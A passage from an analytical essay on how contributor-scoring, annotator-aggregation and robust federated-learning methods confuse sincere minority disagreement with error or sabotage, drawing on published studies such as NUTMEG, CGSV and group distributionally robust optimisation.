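Cosine scores treat each contributor's update as a list of parameter changes and compare its direction with that of the average update. A well-known example is CGSV, short for cosine gradient Shapley value, which, as Ukaye and colleagues describe it, rewards clients whose updates align with the average. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|).

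It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

If two contributors to a two-parameter model send the update (1, 0) and a third sends (0, 1), the average is (2/3, 1/3). The cosine similarity to this average is 0.894 for each of the first two and 0.447 for the third. The third contributor gets half the score without contradicting anyone, because they are teaching the model something different, like the only owner of deer photographs. If nine contributors had sent (1, 0) and one had sent (0, 1), that one would have scored only 0.110. If the third of three contributors instead sincerely gives the opposite answer to the same question, sending (−1, 0), the average is (1/3, 0) and the scores are 1, 1 and −1.

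The third contributor can get a perfect score by sending (1, 0) like everyone else, but then the model learns nothing about the second parameter. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* that a contributor can raise their CGSV score this way, by submitting only majority-class data and withholding the minority-class data that nobody else has.

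Ukaye and colleagues simulated five clients, at least one of which held a class that was rare elsewhere. The server weighted the clients' updates by their contribution scores. With CGSV scores, the final model recognised none of the rare-class images in either of two datasets. With plain averaging, it recognised 82% of them in a dataset of clothing pictures and 40% in CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs. CGSV also did much worse than plain averaging on the study's other uneven splits of these datasets, so the rare classes may explain only part of the failure.

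Another of their tests included a free rider, a client who contributes little of use. On CIFAR-10, CGSV identified the free rider well, with an AUROC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When a client with a rare class was also present, the AUROC fell to 0.08, so the free rider usually scored higher than the useful clients. On the clothing pictures it fell less, from 1.00 to 0.79.

CoAst scores clients against later rounds of training, because Wu and colleagues worried that the randomness of training makes any single round a poor guide to a client's worth. The server keeps only the signs of each client's largest parameter changes and averages them, which amounts to a vote on whether each parameter should go up or down. It scores a client by how well their model matches the results of these votes over the next several rounds, so a client who is outvoted every time will keep scoring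 badly. Wu and colleagues assume that the model improves over those rounds, but any measure of improvement depends on whose cases are used.

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) compared cosine scores with Shapley values on four image datasets, using nine clients with uneven data. The average rank correlation was between 0.002 and 0.211, so the two methods ranked clients almost independently. Two new scores proposed in the paper reached correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 with Shapley values. These results are good evidence that cosine scores are a poor substitute for Shapley values, but they don't establish that the Shapley ranking is right. The Shapley values were calculated on a test set with equal numbers from each class, which the researchers assumed to be representative and did not vary.

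Ukaye and colleagues did not test a biased validation set either. They included one method that uses validation data, and that data followed the clients' own distribution. The method's mean accuracy on rare CIFAR-10 classes was 45%, slightly better than plain averaging, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs.

Their own method replaces the average update with a separate check for each class. The server takes a client's model and an image of random noise, then adjusts the image to maximize the model's score for a class such as "deer". A high score suggests that the client trained on many images of deer. The server calculates each client's share of the evidence for every class and averages these shares. Accuracy on the rare classes rose to 91% for clothing and 61% for CIFAR-10.

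This average also implies a reference in which every class counts equally, however common it is among users. The main accuracy measure in the rare-class tests weights classes the same way. Equal weighting is sensible for a model that must recognise rare diseases. It would not settle a dispute between clients who label the same picture differently, because the check detects how firmly a model has learned a label, not whether the label was right.

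### Rewarding difference

Some scores reward contributors for being different from one another, or for having varied data. One of these is volume, which Sim and colleagues define as √det(XᵀX), where X is a table of inputs with a row for each record and a column for each feature. Volume is large when the records spread out in many directions. A dataset with the two records (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a volume of 1. Copying both records doubles the volume, and adding a mistyped record, (3, 3), to the original two raises it to 4.36. Sim and colleagues also designed a version to withstand copying, but not typing errors like this one.

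Volume also ignores the labels, so Sim and colleagues note that a contributor could submit wrong answers without losing any value. For "tea at six", northern and southern phones would send the same input with different labels, and volume would score them the same. This protects the minority from a low score, but it equally protects a phone that picks its labels at random.

The reference here depends on the columns of X, so whoever chooses the features decides which differences count. If a hospital's table records age and blood pressure but not language, two patients who differ only in language look identical. Volume also increases with coverage in any recorded direction, whether or not any future user's case lies there.

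### Payment by comparison with peers

Peer-based payment tries to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, describe an established method called correlated agreement. It looks at two people's answers to many shared tasks and calculates, for each pair of answers a and b,

Δ(a, b) = P(a and b together) − P(a) P(b).

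Δ measures how much more often the first person answers a when the second answers b than expected by chance. A pair of answers to the same task scores 1 if its Δ is positive and 0 otherwise. The server then subtracts the score for a pair of answers to two different tasks, so someone who always gives the same answer earns nothing on average.

Suppose two annotators each mark half of a set of posts as offensive, and always agree. Matching answers have a Δ of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and opposite answers have a Δ of −1/4. The annotators score an average of 1 when they judge the same post and 0.5 when they judge different posts, so the average payment is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the second annotator reverses every label, opposite answers have the positive Δ instead, and the average payment is still 0.5. Witt and colleagues confirmed the problem in a simulation, where a client who flipped signs damaged the shared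 model and kept a full reward.

Correlated agreement therefore uses any predictable relation to other people's reports as its reference. It penalises dissent less than a cosine score does, since a group that consistently reads certain posts the opposite way could earn full pay. However, a saboteur could also earn full pay. Even careful annotators may earn almost nothing if their judgements depend on something their peers never notice, because their answers are statistically unrelated to anyone else's.

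Witt and colleagues propose to pay only for identical answers. In the example, this cuts the reversing annotator's average payment to −0.5. But two annotators who both reverse their labels still earn as much as two honest ones, so the method has to assume that most participants are honest. It also assumes that each task has one true answer, hidden from everyone. Under these assumptions, anyone who systematically contradicts the majority must be wrong.

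Witt and colleagues use the method in federated learning without a test set by treating the sign of each parameter change as an answer. They argue that uneven data do little harm, because all clients are reducing the same loss and their signs need only be better than random. They checked this on handwritten digits and news topics, where clients had different shares of each class but could agree on the right label. If two clients disagree about the label, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) may both be honest updates, and there is no common best direction until somebody decides how to weight them.

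### Scoring everyone on everyone's data

A federation can score every contributor on every contributor's data and publish the whole matrix, just as an evaluator can publish a separate score for each group. Sim and colleagues use a scheme like this when no independent validation set is available. Each contributor sets aside some data for testing, a quarter in the main experiments. A mediator trains models on the rest and calculates every contributor's Shapley value on each test set.

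For the three people who disagreed about the joke on religion, the matrix would look like this if each of them used their own answer as test data:

| Contributor | Tested on A1's answer | Tested on A2's answer | Tested on B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.255 | 0.255 | −0.356 |
| A2 | 0.255 | 0.255 | −0.356 |
| B | −0.370 | −0.370 | 0.519 |

The two camps are obvious here, but a single score for B would hide them. With real data, the columns would be less reliable, especially for small contributors. A phone with five examples has only one or two available for testing.

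Turning the matrix into payments requires a further rule. Sim and colleagues add up each row but leave out contributors' scores on their own test data, so that no contributor is tempted to rig that data. By this rule A1 and A2 would each get about −0.10, and B would get −0.74. With the omitted scores included, A1 and A2 would each get 0.15, and B would get −0.22. The rule removes the only favourable score in B's row, while A1 still benefits from A2's test data. Using a column for each group would reduce this problem if every group had several members who could test one another.

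Adding up the scores is also a choice of weights, because it counts each contributor's test set equally. Hospitals could instead weight the columns by number of patients, or pay each contributor according to their best column, in which case B would earn more than A1. They could avoid choosing weights by paying everyone a flat fee, but not when releasing a single model, because it has to give some answer to the cases on which they disagree.

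### What dishonest test data can gain

Contributors who supply test data may choose it dishonestly. In one experiment, Sim and colleagues generated 1,000 records from a known formula and divided them among three contributors. The largest contributor then added invented records with wrong values, from outside the range of its real data. When its own test data counted towards its reward, the contributor gained, because nobody else's data could predict the invented records. Excluding its test data usually made honesty the most rewarding choice, except when contributors set aside half of their data for testing instead of a quarter. Copying records then earned a higher reward, so Sim and colleagues recommend small test sets.

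Even when the dishonest contributor could not gain directly, its invented test records lowered the other two contributors' rewards. If contributors share a fixed budget in proportion to their scores, one of them can get a larger share just by lowering the others' scores.

Everybody-Else, one of the new scores from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, has the same weakness. All clients use a common test set, but each client's score depends only on results that the other clients report. A client therefore cannot raise its own score directly, but it can lower the others' scores by misreporting. In a test with six clients and brain scan data, one client had 27% to 31% of the influence on each of the others' scores. The researchers suggest using medians or looking for anomalous reports, but these methods could also discount an honest client with unusual results.

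Clients can cheat without touching the test data. Shapley values depend on models for many coalitions, and clients can supply different data for each. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a client improves its data where a better model would raise its score and spoils the data where a worse model would. This increased the client's Shapley value by up to 210%. The paper also presents a variant, Truth-Shapley, designed to remove the incentive to misreport data this way, but it still takes the evaluator's measure of performance as given.

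Sim and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for when the mediator does have a validation set and keeps it secret. They score data by how much more probable it makes the validation records, and prove that contributors get the highest expected score by submitting what they truly know. The proof assumes that everyone accepts the same statistical model, that the other contributors are honest, and that the validation data reflect the same underlying truth as the contributors' data. When they changed the formula that generated the validation data, honest submissions still scored highest if the change was small. If it was large, a contributor could score higher by withholding half of its records or adding mislabelled ones.

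The guarantee therefore protects honest contributors only if the reference roughly matches what they believe. A northern phone scored against a southern validation set could gain by withholding its users' real answers. Keeping the validation records secret is meant to prevent this, since contributors who know the records can discard data that don't fit. But secrecy also prevents contributors from checking whose cases the set contains. The mediator could publish each group's share and keep the individual records private, but a contributor who knew that the reference was mostly southern would still know which answers to withhold.

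## Telling disagreement from error and bad faith

Contributors can get low scores for reasons that call for different responses. Suppose an annotator marks a post "fine" when the evaluator's label is "offensive". The annotator may have been careless, misreading the post or clicking without reading it. They may have made a factual error because they did not know that one of the words is a slur. They may know what the word means and whom it targets, but sincerely disagree about what counts as offensive. Or they may have deliberately given a false answer to damage the model or steer it. All four cases look the same in the data. An evaluator has good reason to discard careless answers, correct mistaken ones and exclude saboteurs, but not to treat sincere disagreement the same way, because the model may have to serve people who share that view.

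### Why agreement with the majority cannot separate them

Sincere disagreement, error and bad faith can all produce the same rate of agreement with the majority label. In a simple case, the items are yes-or-no and the majority label is always the answer a careful member of the majority would give. A careful minority annotator who differs from the majority on 20% of items then agrees with the label 80% of the time. So does a majority annotator who answers at random on 40% of items, because half of those random answers match the label by luck. In general, sincere disagreement on a share d of the items produces the same rate as random answers on a share 2d. A false belief that affects a fifth of the items would also produce 80%, as would a saboteur who reversed one answer in five.

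Correcting for chance doesn't help. If the majority says yes to half of the items, chance would produce agreement half the time, and Cohen's kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 for everyone in this example. They would all have failed the Bangladeshi sentiment project's threshold of 0.65 but passed InstructGPT's 75% cutoff.

Agreement also depends on the question. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied web texts in African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. Their three annotators were all native speakers who had studied linguistics. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.747 on whether a text contained features of the variety, 0.188 on whether a language model should produce such a text, and −0.021, no better than chance, on whether the text reinforced stereotypes. Because the same people answered all three questions,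 carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the low agreement on the last two.

High agreement can also mislead. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by type of violence. The researchers focused on getting their annotators to agree, and succeeded, but the result put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama, which few viewers would have accepted.

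### Models that estimate competence

Statisticians have long tried to improve on counting how often annotators agree. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating annotators' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a guess at those answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rate by how often they disagree with that guess. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

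In the simplest case, with two equally common labels and errors equally likely in both directions, an annotator with estimated accuracy a gets a voting weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). A majority annotator who makes errors on one item in twenty has an estimated accuracy of 95% and a weight of 2.94. A careful minority annotator with an estimated accuracy of 80% gets a weight of 1.39, less than half as much. The lower weight applies to every item, including those on which the two groups disagree.

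MACE, a widely used successor from 2013, models each annotator as giving the true label with probability θ, which measures competence, and otherwise "spamming", which means picking a label without regard to the item. If those picks split evenly between yes and no, the expected rate of agreement with the true label is θ + (1 − θ)/2, so an annotator who agrees 80% of the time gets θ = 0.6. That is correct for the majority annotator who answers at random on 40% of items, but the true value for the careful minority annotator is 1.

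Both models assume that every item has a single true answer. This is reasonable for a task like reading a number plate, where the models can identify good annotators even without an answer key. On a divisive question, the same assumption makes the models count every minority view as evidence of incompetence.

### One truth for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, relax the assumption so that each group has its own true answer. NUTMEG is the name of their model, which needs to know every annotator's group. It treats the labels as if the following steps had produced them:

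1. For each item i and group k, draw a true label Tᵢₖ, with all labels equally likely.
2. For each annotator j who labels item i, decide whether they spam, which happens with probability 1 − θⱼ.
3. If they don't spam, they give their own group's true label.
4. If they do, they draw a label at random according to their personal spamming habits, ξⱼ.

The fitting procedure finds the values of θ, ξ and T that best explain the observed labels. If the minority annotators all say no to an item and the majority annotators all say yes, the best explanation is usually that the groups have different answers and nobody is spamming. If one minority annotator keeps contradicting the rest of the minority, the model attributes this to that annotator. "Spam" covers any departure from the group's label, so the model separates group disagreement from spam but does not distinguish between carelessness, individual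 error and sabotage.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where the true answers are known. They created 500 items with two possible labels and 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and the rest in a minority. On "divisive" items, the two groups had opposite true answers. The share of divisive items ranged from none to all, and the average rate of spam from 0 to 25%. Each item received five annotations. As divisive items became more common, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method, MACE and two related models recovered fewer of the minority's answers. NUTMEG still recovered most of them, and its performance on the majority's answers stayed about the same. Averaged over all runs, the correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE.

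NUTMEG still recovered the minority's answers less accurately than the majority's, and its accuracy on them fell by a further 4.22% on average as spam rose from none to 25%. The main cause is a shortage of data. If five annotators per item are drawn at random from a pool that is 20% minority, about a third of the items get no minority annotator. In a further simulation, a group that made up 30% of the pool needed five annotations per item for 92% accuracy, while one that made up 10% would have needed more than 15. Collecting more labels from everyone is therefore an inefficient way to learn a small group's answers, and it is better to recruit more of its members.

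The simulation also favours NUTMEG because it generated the data in nearly the way the model assumes. It had two known groups, one truth for each group, and spammers who chose labels at random. No annotators shared a false belief or coordinated. Even so, NUTMEG overestimated disagreement when divisive items were rare, so it treated some spam as a group's opinion.

Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a collection of politeness and offensiveness ratings that records annotators' gender, age, race and education. They trained classifiers on labels from NUTMEG and from other methods, then compared the predictions with the full spread of ratings from new annotators. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels gave the closest match, ahead of majority vote, MACE and the raw annotations. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think the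 demographic groups did not differ systematically on offensiveness, since people disagreed about things like vulgar language in a friendly message. They also left out any group that supplied 5% of the annotations or less, so that the remaining groups had enough data. This is statistically sensible, but it excludes the smallest groups' views before the model runs.

### What annotation projects do in practice

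Nobody seems to know how often projects filter annotators by agreement. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent figures, using a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in computational linguistics. Papers reported some filtering after collection for 28.1% of the tasks published from 2018 to 2021 and for 23.9% of those from 2022 to 2025. That category includes attention checks, questions with known answers and the removal of faulty items, so filtering by agreement can account for only part of it. Unreported filtering could make the true figure higher. The category is also hard to code, and two human readers of the same paper agreed about it only 66% of the time.

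In the later period, papers reported settling disagreements by majority vote for 12.0% of tasks and keeping the full spread of labels for 0.6%. Most reported no procedure. Among papers that used crowdworkers, 72% of those on subjective and social topics, such as hate speech and bias, reported filtering or validation, compared with 62.5% of the others. Quality control therefore seems to be more common where an unusual answer is more likely to be sincere.

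Some outvoted answers can be defended. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, took 100 disputed posts from a dataset about sexism on Twitter. An expert judged each minority label valid if it could be explained and justified, and noise otherwise. The expert found 69% valid. Gendered compliments, such as a tweet comparing women to delicate flowers, were a common source of dispute. But the test doesn't show whether the annotator was careful. On a borderline yes-or-no question, a random answer will often be defensible, so some of the 69% could still be the result of carelessness.

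The choice of label can change a model's predictions more than it changes the dataset. Pandya and colleagues trained models on the majority's labels and, for comparison, on whichever label the fewest annotators had chosen. The switch raised the share of posts labelled sexist from 31.5% to 34.3% in the test data and from 28.3% to 48.6% in one model's predictions.

### Robust aggregation and rare data

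The problem is harder in federated learning, because the server receives only updates, not the cases behind them. Researchers call a client "Byzantine" if it may send anything, whether because of a fault or an attack. Robust aggregation replaces the ordinary average of the updates with a rule whose result a few such clients cannot change much.

The median, for example, discards the update of an honest contributor who alone has deer photographs just as it discards an attacker's. In the earlier case, two contributors send (1, 0) and a third sends (0, 1). Taking the median of each parameter separately gives (1, 0), which discards everything the third contributor had to add. If the third contributor is a saboteur who sends (0, 100), the average is (2/3, 33.3), which would ruin the model, while the median is still (1, 0).

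Other methods also judge an update by its distance from the rest. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey, describes one that selects the update closest to its neighbours and another that drops updates far from the mean. It warns that both rely on clients having similar data. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) identifies the other assumption, that poisoned updates lie far from benign ones. With non-iid data, honest updates can also lie far from the others.

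Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, measured the drawbacks of one defence. For each parameter, the server counts how many updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If the margin is too small, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the average update. In their experiment, one of ten clients tried to plant a backdoor in a classifier of colour photographs. It added a small plus sign to its pictures and labelled them all "horse", so that the model would learn to classify any picture with a plus sign as a horse.

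When the clients' data were most uneven, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 30%. It also lowered overall accuracy from 72% to 57% and widened the gap between the best and worst recognised classes from 57 percentage points to 90, so the model must have recognised its worst class less than 10% of the time. When the data were more even, the gap grew only from about 35 points to 46. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu compared classes, not contributors, but a client whose pictures mostly belonged to the worst class would have got very little from the model. More recently, *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (2025) reports that three methods for robust training can introduce unfairness.

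Newer defences try to handle uneven data. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that two established defences are mathematically equivalent and can give biased results when data differ greatly and outliers are numerous. Both limit the influence of a distant update without removing it, so a large group of attackers can still shift the outcome. The paper proposes a penalty that grows with the square of the distance up to a cutoff and then stays flat, so an update beyond the cutoff has no influence. This protects better against attackers, but it makes the choice of cutoff more important, because an update from an honest client with very unusual data could also fall beyond it and be ignored.

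The opposite policy is to give struggling clients more weight, and it has the opposite weakness. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, point out that a model has a high loss both on clients with rare data, because it has seen too little of it, and on clients with wrong labels. Methods that favour high-loss clients therefore boost the mislabelled data. In an experiment on brain scans, they did worse than ordinary averaging. Adding a standard defence against wrong labels reduced the weight of the mislabelled clients, but it reduced the weight of the rare ones as well. (The same difficulty returns in any attempt to train for the worst-served group.)

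FedPCA, the proposed solution, also measures how cleanly the model's internal representation of a client's cases separates into clusters, which doesn't depend on the labels. If the loss is high and the clusters are blurred, the model probably hasn't learned this kind of case yet, and the client should get more attention. If the loss is high but the clusters are clear, the model has apparently learned to tell the cases apart, and the labels are the likely problem. In that case, the server either drops the client's data or keeps only the cases on which the model is confident and replaces their labels with the model's predictions.

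This is a clever way to separate rare data from wrong labels, but it would fail on "tea at six". A model trained mostly in the south would handle the northern phones' messages easily and give the southern answer with confidence. The northern labels would produce a high loss, and FedPCA could classify them as mistakes. The second version of the method would then replace "meal" with "drink" on the northerners' own phones.

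### Filters for pretraining text

Filters for web text raise a further difficulty because the writers never answered the evaluator's question. A student reviewing a restaurant for a school newspaper isn't trying and failing to write like Wikipedia. None of the four reasons for departure fits the student's review very well, although the label "low quality" suggests carelessness.

Scores like those from the replica of GPT-3's filter, which tended to favour newspapers from wealthier and more urban schools, are a poor measure of effort. Gururangan and colleagues also ran the filter on 12,100 essays from an English-language examination. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the set topic predicted the scores much better. Essays about advertising scored far higher than essays about travelling in groups, perhaps because the latter invited personal stories. Among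 the newspapers, the social effects were real but individually small. With other factors held constant, a newspaper's average score was one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high.

Deas and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on more recent filters. They tested 16 on web pages, using a classifier to pick equal numbers of texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts, so a formal reference collection does not always produce this result.

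Deas and colleagues themselves document a serious problem with identifying the texts. The first part of their study used another web collection, C4, and they asked native speakers to check samples from it. Among texts that the classifier rated at least 90% likely to be African American Language, the speakers found features of the variety in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. If the test of the filters contained similar material, some of what the filters rejected was junk. The filters did tend to favour transcripts of real conversations over lyrics and tweets, but the study did not compare those transcripts with ones of white speakers. The evidence suggests a bias but does not show how large it is.

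A list of banned words, a cruder filter, had a clearer effect on C4, which exists in versions with and without it. According to the counts in *Data Caricatures*, the list removed about 8% of all documents and 37% of those that the classifier had identified as African American Language. As intended, it also removed many texts that the annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyped. The same doubts about identification apply, but the difference is large.

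Changing the reference collection does not necessarily remove such biases. Nait Saada and colleagues found that filters can pick up incidental features such as a document's length, even when the reference texts come from the task the developers care about. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, in which an existing language model rates each page against a written definition of quality. Other people can at least read that definition and object to it, but they would still need to check how the model applies it to different kinds of writing.

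### Where groups come from

NUTMEG and similar methods need information about which annotators belong to the same group, and most projects don't record this. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined annotation tasks from 2022 to 2025 and found that papers reported annotators' gender for 8.3% of them, age for 7.3% and political orientation for 0.7%. Collecting more of this information reduces annotators' privacy, and it may still miss the division that matters, as the offensiveness ratings suggest.

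Ivey and colleagues also mention, but did not test, forming the groups from the annotators' answers. This would find divisions that demographic questions miss. But it weakens the evidence that a group's answers are sincere, because the similarity of those answers would be used both to identify the group and to show its sincerity. People who had all misunderstood the same instruction would also form a group.

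The number of groups matters as much as their source. With a single group, NUTMEG works much like MACE and attributes all dissent to individual failings. If each annotator is a separate group, no answer can differ from the group's truth, so the model cannot detect carelessness. Any grouping between these extremes determines which dissenters count as a minority and which count as noise. For example, a conservative in a mostly liberal demographic group is an outlier even if many conservatives in other groups would agree.

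Saboteurs can exploit this. Suppose a small group has 15 honest annotators, and someone registers 16 false accounts that claim the same background and give the same answers. NUTMEG would probably take the false accounts' answers as the group's truth and rate the honest members as spammers. An attacker needs fewer false accounts to take over a smaller group. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, treats very similar updates as a warning sign because one attacker may control all the clients that sent them. This protects against false accounts, but honest members of a close-knit group may also send very similar updates.

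A group may also be sincere, consistent and wrong. If many annotators believe that a dangerous drug is safe in pregnancy, a model with one truth per group will record this as their true answer. Kraus and Kroll offer a partial solution by placing labelling tasks on a scale. Tasks with observable answers, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, are at one end, where disagreement is noise. Tasks that clear instructions can mostly define, such as identifying what an image shows, are in the middle. Tasks that draw on people's own beliefs and experiences, such as recognising sexist language, are at the other end, where much of the disagreement is worth keeping, though Kraus and Kroll stress that some of it is still noise.

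The scale is harder to apply when one question mixes fact and value, such as whether a post is offensive. A project can then ask about the facts and the judgement separately. A factual mistake is an error even if a whole group makes it, so designers who want a model to reflect several views can accept differences in judgement without accepting factual mistakes.

### Evidence beyond the answers themselves

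Four more kinds of evidence help distinguish the reasons for departing from a reference. The table shows what an evaluator would typically see.

| Reason for departure | Same items asked again | Reason given | Agreement within the group | Items with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answers change | Missing or beside the point | Low | Mistakes throughout |
| Factual error | Answers stay the same | Rests on a false claim | High if others share the belief | Mistakes on that subject |
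| Sincere disagreement | Answers stay the same | Appeals to a value or to local usage | High if others share the view | Correct |
| Sabotage | Answers stay the same if planned | Imitates a sincere reason | High if coordinated | Correct if the saboteur wants to pass |

Asking the same questions twice helps distinguish the two annotators described at the start of this section, who both agreed with the majority 80% of the time. The careful minority annotator gives the same answer both times. The annotator who answers at random on 40% of items gives the majority's answer with probability 0.8 each time, so if the lapses are independent, the two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The same calculation applies between annotators: two careful members of the minority agree on every item, while two equally careless members of the majority agree on only 68%. Repetition works less well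 with people who remember their earlier answers or always choose the first option when bored.

Items with known answers also help distinguish the careless annotator from the careful minority annotator. On 20 yes-or-no items, the careless annotator has about a 1% chance of getting all of them right, while the careful minority annotator should do so easily. The check works only if the two groups agree on the answers. If the evaluator's answer key includes items they dispute, the check becomes another test of agreement with the evaluator.

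Stated reasons are the best way to distinguish a factual error from a disagreement. An evaluator can check the claim that a word is not a slur, but no reference book can settle whether a rude joke about a politician goes too far. However, reasons have become easy to fake, because a careless annotator or a saboteur can ask a language model for one. In the study of sexism labels, Pandya and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether the minority's label was valid and, if so, why. It reached the same verdict as the expert 87% of the time.

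The cases in the last two rows of the table can look identical, and no amount of labelling data will fully separate them. A patient saboteur can repeat answers faithfully, pass the items with known answers, give good reasons and recruit others to do the same. An evaluator needs other evidence to find such people, such as whether one person controls several accounts or whether someone is paying for particular answers. These checks are also fallible, and they can deter honest people who have reason to stay anonymous.

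Sincerity also doesn't determine whether an answer should be used. A contributor may honestly want the assistant to help people harass their neighbours, and may say so consistently and with full knowledge of the facts. The evaluator can have good reasons to reject the answer, but they concern how the model should treat other people. If the project records the rejection as a failed quality check, nobody can see or contest the evaluator's decision about values.

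## Training for the worst-served group

Rejecting contributors is risky when careless and sincere answers can look alike. Developers can instead keep everyone's data and change what training aims for. Mohri and colleagues, who found no good reason to treat the sample-weighted pool as the target, propose an alternative for developers who don't know who will use their model. They assume that the future users' distribution is some mixture of the groups' distributions, D_λ = Σₖ λₖDₖ, and treat the weights λ as unknown. The developers only name a set Λ of weights that they consider possible. The agnostic loss of a model h is its average loss under the least favourable weights in that set:

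L_Λ(h) = max_{λ ∈ Λ} Σₖ λₖ Lₖ(h),

where Lₖ(h) is the model's average loss on group k. Training looks for the model with the smallest agnostic loss. Whichever weights in Λ turn out to be correct, the model's average loss will not exceed that value, apart from sampling error.

The formula becomes simpler if Λ is the full simplex, meaning it contains every possible set of weights. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight is on it. The agnostic loss is then the largest group loss, and the agnostic objective becomes the minimax objective, which is to choose the model whose largest group loss is as small as possible. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use the same argument for data held in one place in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their name for the method, group distributionally robust optimisation,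 is now common.

For "tea at six", with north and south as the groups, "drink" has a loss of 1 in the north and "meal" has a loss of 1 in the south. A model that tosses a coin has an expected loss of 0.5 in both, so the minimax objective prefers the coin to either definite answer. It would still do so if the north had a single phone, because the size of a group plays no part in the formula. (Whether a tiny group should count as much as a huge one is an old dispute, in which the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi took opposite sides.)

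### A game between the model and the weights

Mohri and colleagues treat training as a game. One player adjusts the model's parameters w to lower the loss, and the other adjusts the weights λ to raise it. Each step of their algorithm does the following:

1. Estimate every group's loss under the current model.
2. Move w a little in the direction that lowers the λ-weighted loss, as in ordinary training.
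3. Add to each group's weight a small multiple of that group's loss.
4. Replace the new weights with the nearest ones in Λ.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.288 and 0.837, and the multiple is 0.1. Step 3 gives 0.529 and 0.584, which add up to more than 1. The nearest valid weights are 0.473 and 0.527, so the group with the higher loss now counts for slightly more. The algorithm returns the average of the models from all the steps. If the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, the expected gap between the averaged model's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

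The game settles at final weights λ*. For convex losses, the model that solves the agnostic problem also minimises the ordinary average loss under λ*. Agnostic training therefore still has a reference distribution, but the algorithm derives it from the groups' losses, whereas ordinary training takes it from the sample sizes.

### What pooling can cost

Mohri and colleagues argue against pooling with a proposition about two groups of equal size who face the same question. Everyone in one group answers 1, while the other group splits evenly between 1 and 0. The model predicts a probability p that the answer is 1, and its log loss on a case is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct answer.

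Three quarters of the pooled answers are 1, so the pooled model predicts 3/4. The minimax model predicts 1/2.

| Model | Loss, unanimous group | Loss, divided group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, p = 3/4 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.562 |
| Minimax, p = 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The pooled model's worst-group loss is higher by ln(2/√3), or 0.144. This difference comes entirely from the target, and more data would not shrink it, because the calculation already assumes that the developers know both distributions exactly.

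The proposition shows that pooling can be worse by the minimax standard, but it does not show that the minimax model is better overall. Switching from pooling to minimax training lowers the divided group's loss by 0.144 but raises the unanimous group's loss by 0.405. The unanimous group's prediction becomes no better than a coin toss, although its answer was perfectly predictable. The final weights λ* place all the weight on the divided group, so the unanimous group's data do not influence the model.

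### Why rare groups make training less certain

A model can do well on a sample and badly on the population behind it, especially if the sample is small. Mohri and colleagues prove a bound on this gap that holds for all weights in Λ at once. It depends on a quantity they call skewness,

s(λ) = m Σₖ λₖ² / mₖ,

where mₖ is the number of examples from group k and m is the total. Skewness is 1 when the weights match the sample shares, and it rises as they move away. One term of the bound is proportional to √(s(λ)/m), so m/s(λ) works like an effective sample size.

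One of their experiments uses Adult, a census dataset with 32,561 training examples, of which 413 describe people with doctorates. If each group's weight matches its share of the sample, the effective sample size is 32,561. If the two groups count equally, it falls to about 1,631. If the doctorate holders get all the weight, it falls to 413, because the other 32,148 examples no longer count, and this term of the bound becomes nearly nine times as large as it is when the weights match the sample shares.

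Based on the bound, Mohri and colleagues add a penalty to the objective. The penalty grows with the skewness, so it discourages weights far from the sample shares. This makes training more stable but pulls the reference back towards the pool, which they set out to replace. Developers who need the penalty because a group supplied few examples will protect that group less.

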